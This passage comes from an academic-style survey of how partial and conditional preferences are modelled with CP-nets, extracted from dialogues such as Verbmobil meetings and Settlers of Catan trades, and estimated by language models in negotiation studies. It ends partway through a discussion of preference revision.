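Each stated preference holds other things being equal. "Day over night" means that a day flight is better than a night flight with the same number of stops, not that every day flight is better than every night flight.

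To compare two flights, we change one variable at a time. Boutilier and colleagues call a change an improving flip if the tables rank the new value above the old one. The traveller prefers one flight to another if a series of improving flips leads from the second to the first. Starting from the night flight with a stop, we can remove the stop, then move the flight to the daytime, then put a stop back in:

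night with a stop → night nonstop → day nonstop → day with a stop

Each step is an improvement, so the three statements rank all four flights. They also imply that the time matters more than the stops, because the nonstop day flight, which has the wrong number of stops, ranks above the nonstop night flight, which is at the wrong time. The traveller never said this, but it follows from reading "day over night" as true whatever the number of stops.

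With more variables, some pairs of outcomes usually remain unranked. Suppose the traveller also wants an aisle seat if there is a stop and a window seat if there isn't. There are now eight possible flights, and the five statements rank 27 of the 28 pairs. The unranked pair is a nonstop night flight with a window seat and a nonstop day flight with an aisle seat. The night flight violates only the preference about time, while the day flight violates two less important preferences, about the stop and the seat. The pair is unranked because no series of improving flips leads from either flight to the other.

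The forward sweep is an easy way to find the best outcome. We begin with the variables that don't depend on any others, give each its best value, and then follow the arrows to the rest. For the traveller, this gives a day flight, then a stop, then an aisle seat. If only night flights are left, we fix the time at night and sweep through the other variables to get a nonstop flight with a window seat. The sweep visits each variable once. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can take much longer, because the series of flips between them may be very long.

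A CP-net can also represent Ana's preferences. If money and free time are two variables with no arrow between them, and more of each is better, improving flips reproduce her ranking, including the pairs it leaves unranked. But the net can't record that an hour of free time is worth more than one unit of money and less than two, because each statement in a CP-net compares values of a single variable. Boutilier and colleagues mention an extension that can state which variable matters more, such as that a better seat matters more than a better airline on a night flight, but it can't state a rate of exchange between them.

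### Unranked is different from tied

Boutilier and colleagues first assume that people fill in every line of every table, then consider what happens if they don't. If the traveller hasn't said whether they want a stop when flying by day, we can't flip between the two day flights in either direction. If they had said they don't mind, we could flip in both directions.

In both cases, none of the flights is better than either day flight. But a traveller who doesn't mind stops by day ranks the two day flights equally, and therefore ranks the day flight with a stop above the nonstop night flight. If the traveller hasn't said whether they mind stops by day, we can't compare the day flight with a stop to the nonstop night flight, because they may turn out to dislike stops by day too.

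Recording a gap as a tie can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose the traveller wants a stop by day and a nonstop flight at night, but has said nothing about whether day or night is better. If we write this down as indifference between day and night, we get

day with a stop ≻ day nonstop ∼ night nonstop ≻ night with a stop ∼ day with a stop

where ∼ marks a tie. The day flight with a stop is now better than itself. If we leave day and night unranked, there is no contradiction.

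Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004), in *mCP nets*, introduced partial CP-nets to combine the preferences of several people. In these nets, some variables have no ranking of their own. In their example, Bob wants cheese if Alice has cheese and dessert if she has dessert. Alice's choice appears in Bob's net only as a condition. Rossi and colleagues describe Bob as indifferent to her choice, but they still count a change in it as an improvement if it improves everything in his net that depends on it. If Bob is having dessert, for example, he is better off when Alice switches to dessert too. If a change makes one dependent choice better and another worse, the outcomes are incomparable.

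Asher, Bonzon and Lascarides (2010), in *Extracting and Modelling Preferences from Dialogue*, adapted partial CP-nets to record what a speaker has left unsaid. Their example is "I want to go to the mall to eat something". The speaker wants to eat, and wants to go to the mall if they are going to eat. We don't know whether they would want to go there otherwise. Improving flips give

eat at the mall ≻ eat elsewhere ≻ neither eat nor go to the mall

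Going to the mall without eating is worse than eating there, but we can't compare it with the other two outcomes.

Another sentence from the speaker can fill some or all of these gaps. If they add that they hate the mall on an empty stomach, going there without eating ranks last and the ranking is complete. If they say that they like the mall anyway, going there without eating ranks above doing neither, but we still can't compare it with eating elsewhere.

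Cadilhac and colleagues point out that many dialogue systems would store the original sentence as two separate goals, going to the mall and eating. Such a system might help the speaker get to the mall even after someone has brought them lunch.

### What a single utterance contributes

Asher and colleagues build a speaker's net in two stages. They first work out what preference each utterance expresses, then how it connects to what people said before.

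Saying "I want X" adds a preference for X over not having X. Questions can do the same, since someone who asks "Can we meet next week?" normally wants to meet next week. Asher and colleagues treat negative questions the same way, reading "Shouldn't we go home now?" as expressing a wish to go home.

"I want X and Y" has two readings, which give different nets. Someone who orders fish and wine probably wants both but would still be glad to get one, while someone who wants a left glove and a right glove may have no use for only one.

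| | Fish and wine | Left glove and right glove |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Best | Best |
| Only the first | Better than neither, incomparable with only the second | Tied with neither |
| Only the second | Better than neither, incomparable with only the first | Tied with neither |
| Neither | Worst | Tied with having only one |

A speaker who says "or" is indifferent as long as they get at least one of the two options. The 2011 paper adds a use of "and" that means "or". For example, someone who says they are free on Tuesday and Thursday is offering a choice of days for one meeting.

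A program therefore can't determine from the word "and" which preferences to record. Asher and colleagues assigned each utterance's preferences by hand and didn't try to automate this step.

Asher and colleagues also simplify the relation between what people say and what they want. An utterance creates a public commitment, which the speaker can be held to whether or not they believe or want it. Asher and colleagues treat a commitment to a preference as an actual preference. If someone claims to be busy on Thursday to avoid a colleague, the net correctly records that they don't want to meet on Thursday, but it would record the same thing if they were bluffing.

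### What later utterances do to the net

For the second stage, Asher and colleagues use Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, which Asher and Lascarides developed. The theory divides a conversation into units, usually single clauses, and labels how each one relates to earlier ones, such as by explaining or answering them. Each label has a rule for updating the speaker's net.

| Relation | Example | Update |
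|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "I want to go to the mall to eat something" | Going to the mall now depends on eating |
| Elaboration | "I want wine. I want white wine." | White wine now depends on having wine |
| Follow-up question | "What days are good for you?", after a proposal to meet | The asker takes on the preference behind the proposal, whoever made it |
| Answer of "yes", or an answer to an open question | Naming some free days | The answerer takes on the preferences in the question and adds details |
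| Answer of "no" | "No, I can't" | If the answer is compatible with the preference in the question, it counts as an elaboration, and otherwise as a correction |
| Correction | "In fact, I'm busy on Thursday too" | The speaker replaces or withdraws an earlier preference |

The rules for explanation and elaboration differ only in the order in which the speaker mentions the two wishes. In both, one wish becomes a condition for the other. For example, if the speaker isn't having wine, the net contains no preference about its colour.

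Whether we can infer a preference from an answer depends on the setting. If a colleague asks whether you want to meet next week and you reply with a list of free days, they can reasonably infer that you want to meet. But an employee who says "yes" when a manager asks them to work on Saturday may be giving in, so we can't safely infer that they want to work that day.

Elaborations normally refine a speaker's preferences by adding rankings without removing any, while corrections revise them. Asher and colleagues couldn't find a way to make corrections by changing the net directly, so they change the logical formula for the earlier utterance and rebuild that part of the net. A correction that withdraws a preference can add equilibria, which refinement never does.

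Speakers don't always announce a correction. In *Preference Aggregation with Incomplete CP-nets*, Haret, Novaro and Grandi (2018) let people state preferences under whatever conditions they like and add more later. In their example, Alice is looking for a place to stay in New York and prefers Queens to Brooklyn and Brooklyn to Manhattan. She later adds that she prefers Manhattan to Queens if the place is expensive. A friend would understand this as an exception, but her preferences for expensive places now form a cycle, because her earlier statement applied to all prices. Under the 2011 rules, an addition that makes a net contradictory counts as a correction.

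Cadilhac and colleagues also added rules for two cases that the earlier paper left out. When someone asks about meeting on the morning of the 25th and hears "No, I can't", the problem may be the date or only the time of day. In such cases, the rules change nothing until the speaker says more.

In the other case, both speakers have agreed on a week and then discover that their free days don't overlap. If one of them says the week won't work, this doesn't mean they now prefer to avoid it. Cadilhac and colleagues stop treating that week as a condition for later preferences but keep the original preference for it.

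### Arranging a meeting

Asher and colleagues work through a conversation from the Verbmobil corpus, a collection of dialogues recorded for a project on automatic speech translation. In many of the dialogues, two people are setting up a meeting.

A begins by asking "Shall we meet sometime in the next week?" The question implies that A wants to meet, so A's net now ranks meeting above not meeting. A hasn't asserted this preference, which is why "I do too" would be a strange reply. A then asks which days suit B. This adds no new preference, but any answer will be about how to carry out A's plan to meet.

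B offers some time on almost every day except Friday. By naming days, B takes on A's preference for meeting. B's net also gains preferences that depend on that one. If they meet, B wants it to be on a day from Monday to Thursday, and not on Friday. B then says that Fridays are bad, which explains a preference already in the net and so doesn't change it.

B then remembers being busy on Thursday and corrects the earlier answer, which had the formula "Monday or Tuesday or Wednesday or Thursday, and not Friday". Asher and colleagues move Thursday from the acceptable days to the unacceptable ones and rebuild the net.

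A will be out of town on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so A's net now ranks not meeting above meeting for each of those days. Monday is the only day that B accepts and A hasn't ruled out. A proposes Monday, which adds a preference for Monday to A's net.

| Point in the conversation | A's preferences | B's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| After A's questions | Meet | None yet |
| After B's first answer | Meet | Meet, on Monday to Thursday, not on Friday |
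| After B's correction | Meet | Meet, on Monday to Wednesday, not on Thursday or Friday |
| After A mentions the trip | Meet, not on Tuesday to Thursday | No change |
| After A's proposal | Meet on Monday, not on Tuesday to Thursday | No change |

A's favourite day at the start may have been Friday, as Asher and colleagues point out, but the net records that A is now prepared to meet on Monday. B was presumably busy on Thursday before mentioning it, so the correction changes only A's description of B. The rules don't distinguish between forming a preference while talking and reporting one the speaker already had.

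In the 2010 net, Asher and colleagues join the two parts of B's answer with the "and" that applies to the pair of gloves. As a result, if B can't have any of the first four days, the net represents B as indifferent about Friday, even though B has just called Fridays bad. The 2011 rules avoid this by recording each unavailable day separately.

The 2011 paper also handles the meaning of the words separately from facts about calendars. The rules first treat "Monday" and "Tuesday" as unrelated wishes. A second step adds that a single meeting can't be on both days, and replaces the separate yes-or-no variables with one variable for the day. Using one variable makes the net much smaller, and keeping calendar facts out of the rules lets them work for conversations about other subjects.

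However, if the conversation gives no ranking for some variable, this second step records the missing ranking as indifference. That makes it easier to calculate a best outcome, but in the flight example, where the traveller hadn't ranked day and night, it would create a contradiction.

### How often do people talk like this?

The rules would be of little use if the relations they cover were rare in conversation. Jason Baldridge and Alex Lascarides had already labelled these relations in 100 randomly chosen Verbmobil dialogues. In that corpus, Asher and colleagues count 40 per cent of the units as questions or statements that elaborate a plan to get what someone wants, 10 per cent as revisions or corrections of earlier preferences, and 15 per cent as explanations. The other 35 per cent have no bearing on their model. The 2011 paper uses the same corpus but gives "more than 30%" for the first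 group, without explaining the lower figure.

Speakers therefore develop or change a preference in half of the units. But people arranging a meeting have little to talk about besides their preferences, so we should expect a lower share in other conversations.

A later count gives better support for using conditional preferences. In *Preference Extraction From Negotiation Dialogues*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2012) labelled the options mentioned in each unit of 35 Verbmobil dialogues and how they were connected. They found 184 cases in which one preference depended on another, as in "What about Monday, in the afternoon?", along with 75 cases of "or" and 56 of "and". In 21 dialogues about booking rooms, flights and taxis, they found 37 dependencies, 29 cases of "or" and 31 of "and". A list of separate wishes would lose the dependencies, which were the most common connection in both sets.

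### Do the rules match people's readings?

Cadilhac and colleagues developed the 2011 rules from 20 Verbmobil dialogues and tested them on three others, which had 75 units in total. Three annotators who knew nothing about formal models of preference read the test dialogues, using a manual. For each unit, they wrote down any preferences it expressed and whether it added to earlier preferences or corrected them. The researchers then compared these answers with the results of their rules.

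| | Agreement between rules and annotators | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences expressed in a unit | 75.6% | 77.9% |
| New or updated preferences | 91% | 92.7% |
| Corrections | 85.7% | 81% |

The rules agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, which is as well as one could expect. But three dialogues is a very small test, especially for corrections. If 10 per cent of the units were corrections, as in the whole corpus, there were only seven or eight. The rules agreed with the three annotators on 71, 86 and 100 per cent of the corrections, which matches five, six and seven out of seven. A single different judgment would then change a score by 14 percentage points, so the rules' apparent advantage on corrections is not meaningful.

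The test also used dialogues in which people had already labelled the relations between units. Cadilhac and colleagues hadn't yet written a program to apply the method to raw text. They compared the rules with other people's readings, without asking the original speakers what they wanted.

When the annotators disagreed, it was often about how much to read into an utterance. When one speaker said there was quite a bit to talk about, some annotators inferred a preference for a long meeting, while others found no preference, which was also the result of applying the rules. When a speaker offered Tuesday and Thursday afternoons and later added Monday morning, some annotators inferred from the order that the speaker liked Monday less, while others thought all three were equally good. The rules don't cover such rankings. Another speaker suggested having lunch together and then meeting from one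 to three, and the annotators disagreed about whether the wish to meet depended on the lunch.

The annotators were unsure how to interpret some utterances, such as when one speaker suggested a two-hour meeting and the other called the idea "deadly". The rules also left the net unchanged at that point. In the next utterance, the second speaker agreed to the meeting anyway, and the rules then correctly recorded a preference for two hours.

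### Finding the preferences automatically

In 2012, Cadilhac and colleagues automated the step that Asher and colleagues had done by hand. They used the 35 Verbmobil dialogues and the 21 booking dialogues from websites for people learning English. Their program first had to pick out the phrases that named an option, such as "Monday" or "a direct flight". They scored it with the F-measure, which has a maximum of 100 and is high only if a program finds most of the right phrases and picks few wrong ones.

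The program scored 86.8 on new Verbmobil dialogues and 64.8 on new booking dialogues after training on each kind separately. When Cadilhac and colleagues trained it on Verbmobil and tested it on bookings, it scored 43.2. Calling every noun phrase an option would have scored 44.1. The program did poorly partly because it relied on a list of calendar terms, which helps with meetings but not with hotel rooms. Without the list, it scored 55.8.

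Both the program and human annotators also found it harder to decide how two options were connected in the booking dialogues. The program's average score for telling apart "and", "or" and dependence was 93 for Verbmobil and 59 for bookings. So the update rules may be general, as Cadilhac and colleagues hoped, but the program that supplied their input was not. It also still used relations between units that people had labelled by hand.

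Researchers now use large language models to extract preferences from text. According to *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), these models often lose track of earlier preferences as a conversation gets longer. The paper's remedy is to have the model extract preferences only from the latest exchange and then combine them with a record of the earlier ones. Asher and colleagues' method also keeps a record and updates it after each utterance.

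*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a negotiating system that uses a language model to identify what each utterance is about and whether the speaker is for or against it. For example, the speaker may call an issue important or say they prefer one option to another. The system then updates the probabilities of the speaker's possible preferences, much as Ben would update his beliefs about Ana's type. It assigns probabilities to preferences the speaker hasn't stated instead of leaving them open.

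The system also assumes that what negotiators say about their preferences is broadly true. This is reasonable for the Verbmobil speakers, who both want to agree on a date and would gain little by hiding their free days. It is riskier when people are competing, as in the board game Settlers of Catan, which Cadilhac and colleagues studied next.

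## Can a partial description of preferences predict what negotiators do?

The rules for updating a CP-net after each utterance produce a partial description of what each speaker wants. To predict what the speakers will do, we also need to know how they choose when the description has gaps. Asher and Lascarides propose an answer in their work on conversations between people whose aims conflict.

### Filling gaps by default

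In this account, a reasoner fills gaps in the description of preferences with default rules, which normally hold unless more specific information overrides them. For example, people who state a preference in a cooperative conversation normally have that preference. They also normally want the same things as each other, so if you believe your colleague prefers one plan to another, you normally prefer it too. If no rule applies, the reasoner assumes indifference.

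Asher and Lascarides then rank outcomes by how many preference statements each one violates, with fewer violations ranking higher. If two outcomes violate the same number, the one that violates a statement on which other preferences depend ranks lower.

Counting avoids the contradiction caused by recording the traveller's missing preference between day and night as a tie. A day flight with a stop and a nonstop night flight both satisfy every preference the traveller stated, so they tie for best.

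But counting violated statements also ranks outcomes that a CP-net leaves unranked. For the traveller who also cared about seats, the CP-net doesn't rank the nonstop night flight with a window seat against the nonstop day flight with an aisle seat. Counting puts the night flight first because it violates fewer statements, although the traveller never said how much any of these preferences mattered.

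Once the reasoner has a ranking, they discard any outcome they believe won't happen. Suppose one friend suggests driving to a restaurant, and the other points out that there is nowhere to park. The first friend may still like driving best, but now believes it is impossible and suggests the bus instead. Asher and Lascarides define a CP-solution as whatever is true in all the best remaining outcomes, and people normally intend to bring it about. Asher and Lascarides describe discarding outcomes like this as a crude substitute for maximising expected utility.

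### A witness who doesn't know the prosecutor

Asher and Lascarides apply the method to Bronston, the witness who answered a question about his own Swiss bank accounts by saying that his company had had one. In a simplified version, Bronston can give this evasive reply or refuse to answer, and the prosecutor can take what he says as a "no" or not. Bronston has three preferences:

- He wants the prosecutor to take what he says as a "no".
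- If the prosecutor will do that, he prefers the evasive reply to a refusal.
- If the prosecutor won't, he prefers to refuse.

Together these rank all four outcomes. The best is an evasive reply that the prosecutor takes as a "no", and the worst is an evasive reply that the prosecutor sees through. The two outcomes in which Bronston refuses to answer are in between.

If Bronston believes the prosecutor is gullible, he should give the evasive reply. If he believes the prosecutor is sceptical, he rules out the outcome in which the evasive reply works. He refuses to answer in both of the next-best outcomes, so he should refuse.

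Asher and Lascarides say that if Bronston doesn't know which kind of prosecutor he faces, his partial knowledge of preferences leaves him undecided and he will need to consider something else. Taken literally, however, their definition implies that he should give the evasive reply. Under it, he discards an outcome only if he believes it won't happen. Since he has no view about the prosecutor, he doesn't believe that about his favourite outcome, so he keeps it. This looks like the wishful thinking that discarding outcomes was supposed to prevent.

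Bronston's ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine whether he should evade, because evading is a gamble. Suppose a successful evasion is worth 3 to him, a refusal 1 and a failed evasion 0. He should then evade if the chance that the prosecutor is gullible is above 1/3. If a refusal is worth 2 instead, the chance has to be above 2/3. Both sets of numbers fit his ranking, so he also needs probabilities and cardinal utilities, which the partial description was meant to make unnecessary.

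### Trading in Settlers of Catan

In *Grounding Strategic Conversation*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2013) tested whether partial descriptions of preferences can predict what people do, using chat logs from an online version of the board game Settlers of Catan. Players collect ore, wood, wheat, clay and sheep, and use them to build roads, settlements and cities. The first to reach ten points wins. Players can trade resources, but they must arrange trades in a chat window without knowing exactly what the others hold.

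The logs came from ten games and contained more than 2,000 turns of chat. Two annotators labelled 2,741 units in 511 short dialogues. They marked each unit as an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a refusal or something else, and recorded which resources the speaker was or wasn't willing to give or receive. Their agreement was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

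Most offers leave a lot unspecified. Someone who types "Anybody have any sheep for wheat?" wants sheep and is willing to give wheat in return. They haven't said whom they want to trade with, or whether they would give wheat for anything else.

At the end of a dialogue, the player whose turn it is can trade with any of three opponents, giving one of the five resources and receiving one of the other four. Ignoring quantities, that makes 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 possible trades, plus the option of not trading. Cadilhac and colleagues tried to predict which of these 61 outcomes happened. They adapted their earlier dialogue rules to bargaining.

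| Speaker's move | Change to the speaker's CP-net |
|---|---|
| Offer | The speaker takes on the preferences that others have expressed since the speaker's last turn, and any new preferences depend on those |
| Counteroffer | The same, except that the speaker's new terms replace earlier terms of the same kind, such as what to give |
| Acceptance | The speaker takes on the preferences in the offer and adds any new ones |
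| Refusal | The speaker adds the opposite of the preferences in the offer, and new preferences replace any that conflict with them |
| Anything else | None |

In one dialogue, a player called Rainbow asks whether anyone has clay. The other three players, inca, ariachiba and Kittles, refuse. Rainbow then asks for ore. Kittles has some and wants wheat in return, and they agree to trade.

| Point in the dialogue | Rainbow's net | Kittles's net |
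|---|---|---|
| Rainbow asks for clay | Receive clay | Empty |
| The others refuse | No change yet | Don't give clay |
| Rainbow asks for ore | Don't receive clay from these three, and receive ore | No change |
| Kittles asks for wheat | No change | Don't give clay, give ore, and receive wheat in return |
| Rainbow accepts | Receive ore from Kittles, and give wheat in return | No change |

The rules also keep Rainbow's original wish for clay but mark it as inactive, so it has no effect as long as Rainbow gets ore. The net doesn't separate what Rainbow wants from what Rainbow can get, so it now contains a preference not to receive clay from any of the others, even though Rainbow presumably still wanted it.

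The method then finds the best outcome in each player's net. Rainbow's best outcome is to get ore from Kittles in exchange for wheat, and Kittles's is the same trade. Because the two match, the method predicts this trade, which is the one the players made. If no two players' best outcomes match, it predicts no trade.

Cadilhac and colleagues correctly describe the predicted trade as an equilibrium, since neither player would prefer anything else according to their net. But both players refusing is also an equilibrium, because a trade needs both players' consent and a player whose partner refuses gains nothing by agreeing. The method in effect assumes that two players will make a trade if it is best for both.

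### How many trades did it find?

Cadilhac and colleagues tested the method on the 254 dialogues that contained bargaining. Ninety of these ended in a trade, and two of those had two trades, so there were 92 trades to predict. Always predicting no trade would have been right 64.1 per cent of the time.

They compared the method with four simpler ones, which predict a trade only if someone accepts an offer. The first three take the terms from a single offer or counteroffer and guess at random if it doesn't mention one of the resources. The fourth merges successive offers, keeping earlier terms unless a later offer changes them. The results below use the annotators' labels.

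| Method | Trades fully correct | Trades with a wrong partner or resource | Trades missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 24 | 38 | 30 | 68.0% |
| Last offer | 29 | 31 | 32 | 73.0% |
| Last offer or counteroffer | 39 | 30 | 23 | 77.7% |
| Merged offers | 64 | 5 | 23 | 87.5% |
| CP-nets | 75 | 2 | 15 | 91.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from tracking the terms across offers. In one dialogue, Rainbow asks for clay, ore or wheat, Kittles has wheat, Rainbow offers sheep, and Kittles agrees. The last offer mentions only sheep, but merging the offers gives the whole trade, sheep for wheat. Merging predicts 25 more trades correctly than using the last offer or counteroffer alone.

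CP-nets get another 11 right, a smaller but statistically significant gain. Cadilhac and colleagues attribute it to reasoning about each player's attitude to the current offer. For example, Joel asks for sheep or wheat and offers clay or ore, and Jon offers wheat for clay. They make the trade, but neither types an acceptance, so all four simpler methods miss it. The CP-net method predicts it because the two players' nets match. Cadilhac and colleagues also tried predicting a trade whenever merging produced a complete offer, whether or not anyone accepted. This did worse than requiring an acceptance, which suggests that predicting a trade requires knowing whether both players want it as well as knowing its terms.

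The method did much worse when programs supplied the labels. Its accuracy was 73.4 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for merged offers, and it beat always predicting no trade by about nine points. It predicted the right partner and resources for only 34 of the 92 trades. The programs recognised the names of resources almost perfectly and identified the kind of move correctly in 83 per cent of units. But they could tell whether the speaker wanted to give or receive a resource only 67 per cent of the time. Even people can find this hard, since "anyone wheat for clay?" can mean either.

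The method reaches even the 91.8 per cent by using the whole dialogue. When Rainbow and Kittles have both said yes, it is mostly detecting an agreement they have already made rather than forecasting one. It couldn't have predicted from Rainbow's first message that Rainbow would give wheat for ore.

We also can't tell from the result whether the players' own preferences were partial. Rainbow might have ranked all 61 options from the start and mentioned only the relevant parts of that ranking. The method would work equally well in that case, because it needs only each player's best outcome.

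### Language models and unanswerable comparisons

People now use large language models to act on incomplete statements of what they want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold items for people after a short interview about the items, asking prices and negotiating style. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) proposes having students describe their preferences in their own words and a language model then answer questions about which course bundles they would prefer. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a neutral model has to work out both sides' interests from a short conversation.

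A model in any of these roles may have to make a comparison that the person's statements don't settle. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests whether models detect this. Suppose someone ranks four dishes from best to worst: pizza, sushi, burgers, salad. They should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and salad, because pizza ranks above sushi and burgers rank above salad. But we can't infer from the ranking whether they would prefer pizza and salad to sushi and burgers, since the first bundle contains both the best dish and the worst.

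The researchers gave four models rankings of 50 items and had them compare bundles. All four answered correctly every time the ranking settled which bundle was preferred. When the ranking didn't settle it, GPT-5.2 answered that it was undetermined only 17 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B never did. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held nothing else and the other held more than twenty lower-ranked items.

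The version of Ana who goes by money, and uses free time only to break ties, ranks her outcomes this way. Her rule gives a complete ranking, but nothing in the question implied that the person used it. Asher and Lascarides also complete preferences by default, but they state the default rules and let new information override them. The models' answers rarely included a stated assumption. Hosseini and colleagues also tried counting an answer as correct if it included one, but no model then scored above 23 per cent.

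GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B did no better when the problem was described in ordinary language as someone choosing a meal. GPT-5.2 never identified a comparison of bundles as having no answer, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 2 per cent of the time. Both did better when an item was missing from the ranking, which GPT-5.2 detected 42 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 33 per cent.

Another test used partial rankings. The models received 150 statements about 100 items, each of the form "this item is better than that one", and had to say whether one item was better than another. The answer follows from the statements if a chain of them leads from one item to the other, and the chains in this test had a length of nine. In the table, "open" means the model could answer freely, and "with option" means it chose from a list that included "not enough information".

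| Model | No chain, open | No chain, with option | Chain, open | Chain, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B did well on pairs without a chain, but they also missed most of the chains that did exist, so they treated many ranked pairs as incomparable. All four models found chains of length three every time. When Claude answered freely, it usually chose between unranked items by counting how many others each one beat. Giving it the option to say that there wasn't enough information corrected this, but it then also chose that option for many pairs that the statements did rank. Only Gemini got both ranked and unranked pairs right once it had the option.

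When the models could write and run programs, they stopped making the mistakes that long rankings had caused. But they still gave a definite answer to every bundle comparison that didn't have one, because they wrote the same unstated assumption into their programs. Hosseini and colleagues usually asked 30 questions of each kind, and newer models may do better.

### Negotiating with estimated preferences

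The negotiating system in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* instead treats gaps in what someone has said as uncertainty about a complete utility function. It learns from both offers and talk. It assumes that the probability of someone mentioning an issue as important equals that issue's share of the total weight they put on all issues.

Suppose a negotiator's weight on a project's cost is either 0.6 or 0.2, and the system assigns each value a probability of 50 per cent. If the negotiator says that cost matters, the system makes 0.6 three times as likely as 0.2, so the probability of 0.6 rises to 75 per cent. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) also combines a language model's reading of a dialogue with explicit updating to estimate how the other side ranks its priorities.

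The first system's developers tested it on a simulated negotiation about building a sports facility. Six parties had to settle five issues, and only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. The language model GPT-4.1 played every party in 500 runs of the negotiation with each method.

| How the parties estimated each other's preferences | Agreements among all six |
|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | 37% |
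| The language model estimated the scores directly | 32% |
| Updating on offers alone | 56% |
| Updating on offers and what the parties said | 62% |

As in Settlers of Catan, keeping track of offers accounts for most of the improvement. Adding what the parties said raised the share of unanimous agreements by another 6 percentage points, but reduced the share of deals that satisfied at least five parties, including the two with a veto, from 92 to 89 per cent.

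The full system led to nearly twice as many unanimous agreements as the language model's direct estimates, but more accurate estimates may not be the main reason. When the developers checked one party's estimates of the others' preferences, the average error was almost the same, at 159 for the full system and 163 for the direct estimates.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested more directly whether knowing the other side's preferences helps. Two copies of a language model, each with a complete utility function, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both also received a partial description of the other's preferences, which classed terms as critical, important or flexible. Each condition had 100 negotiations. The utilities below run from 0, where a party would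 walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

| Who received the description | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Describing the buyer's preferences to the seller helped the buyer. There is no sign that it helped the seller, even though a seller who knows what the buyer wants should be able to concede those terms in return for a higher price. The seller did worse, but the loss is small enough that it could be due to chance.

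The models' written reasoning showed that informed buyers had usually identified the seller's main priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got their choice between 63 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded the car model or interior got about the same price as those who didn't.

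Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This did not bring informed parties closer to an efficient deal, and the share of their negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

In negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price, and much more on the first price either side proposed. The opening offer would therefore have predicted the final price better than the weight both utility functions gave to price.

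## How should preferences be revised when something unforeseen turns up?

The negotiators in these tests chose from fixed lists of deals, but people also come across options they had never thought of. Cadilhac and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. She eats a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and immediately likes the spice. She finds that it goes well with soup but not with fish, so she now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. She would still choose fish over soup if there were no turmeric.

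Before this, she preferred fish to every soup she knew. If we record that as "fish over soup", she has to withdraw it, so she is revising her preferences, not just refining them. We could instead say that she had always preferred fish to soup without turmeric, in which case her old ranking survives and gains one new outcome at the top. But she couldn't have put it that way herself, because people can't have a preference about something they have no idea of.

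A utility function over a fixed list of outcomes would have to assign a number to soup with turmeric from the start. Some logicians let the ranking of outcomes change but keep the list fixed. Cadilhac and colleagues object that whoever builds such a model must know every possibility in advance, even if the diner doesn't.

Open-ended offers cause the same problem between players. The test on Settlers of Catan had only 61 possible results because it ignored quantities and promises. A real player can offer you wheat later if you trade clay for wood now and don't block them in the meantime. Players can attach any conditions they like, so nobody can list all the offers. Each player has to concentrate on some part of the game without knowing which part the others are considering. Harsanyi's types don't help, since they also have to be listed in advance.

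### Giving up as little as possible

Cadilhac and colleagues borrow their solution from the study of beliefs. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed rules under which someone who learns something that contradicts their beliefs gives up as little as possible and then adds the new belief. Suppose you believe that every shop in the village closes on Sundays and that the bakery is in the village, and then you find the bakery open on a Sunday. You have to give up only one of these beliefs, and which one depends on how firmly you hold each.

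We revise preferences in the same way, by keeping the largest set of old preferences that is consistent with the new one and then adding the new one. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives an example with three restaurants. Someone prefers the Afghan restaurant (x₁) to the Bangladeshi one (x₂), and the Bangladeshi to the Chinese (x₃). By transitivity, they prefer the Afghan to the Chinese. After trying both menus again, they come to prefer the Chinese to the Afghan.

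The 2011 rules for dialogue would withdraw only the ranking that the new preference contradicts directly, x₁ ≻ x₃. But that leaves a cycle:

x₃ ≻ x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₃

By transitivity, the Chinese restaurant is now better than itself. Cadilhac and colleagues think this causes no problems in dialogue, because speakers avoid contradicting themselves, but they want a rule that also covers preferences people form in other ways.

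The person must therefore give up one of the older preferences as well. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, by Haret and Wallner, uses the same pattern with three films and measures each possible new ranking by how many pairs it reverses.

| New ranking, best first | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

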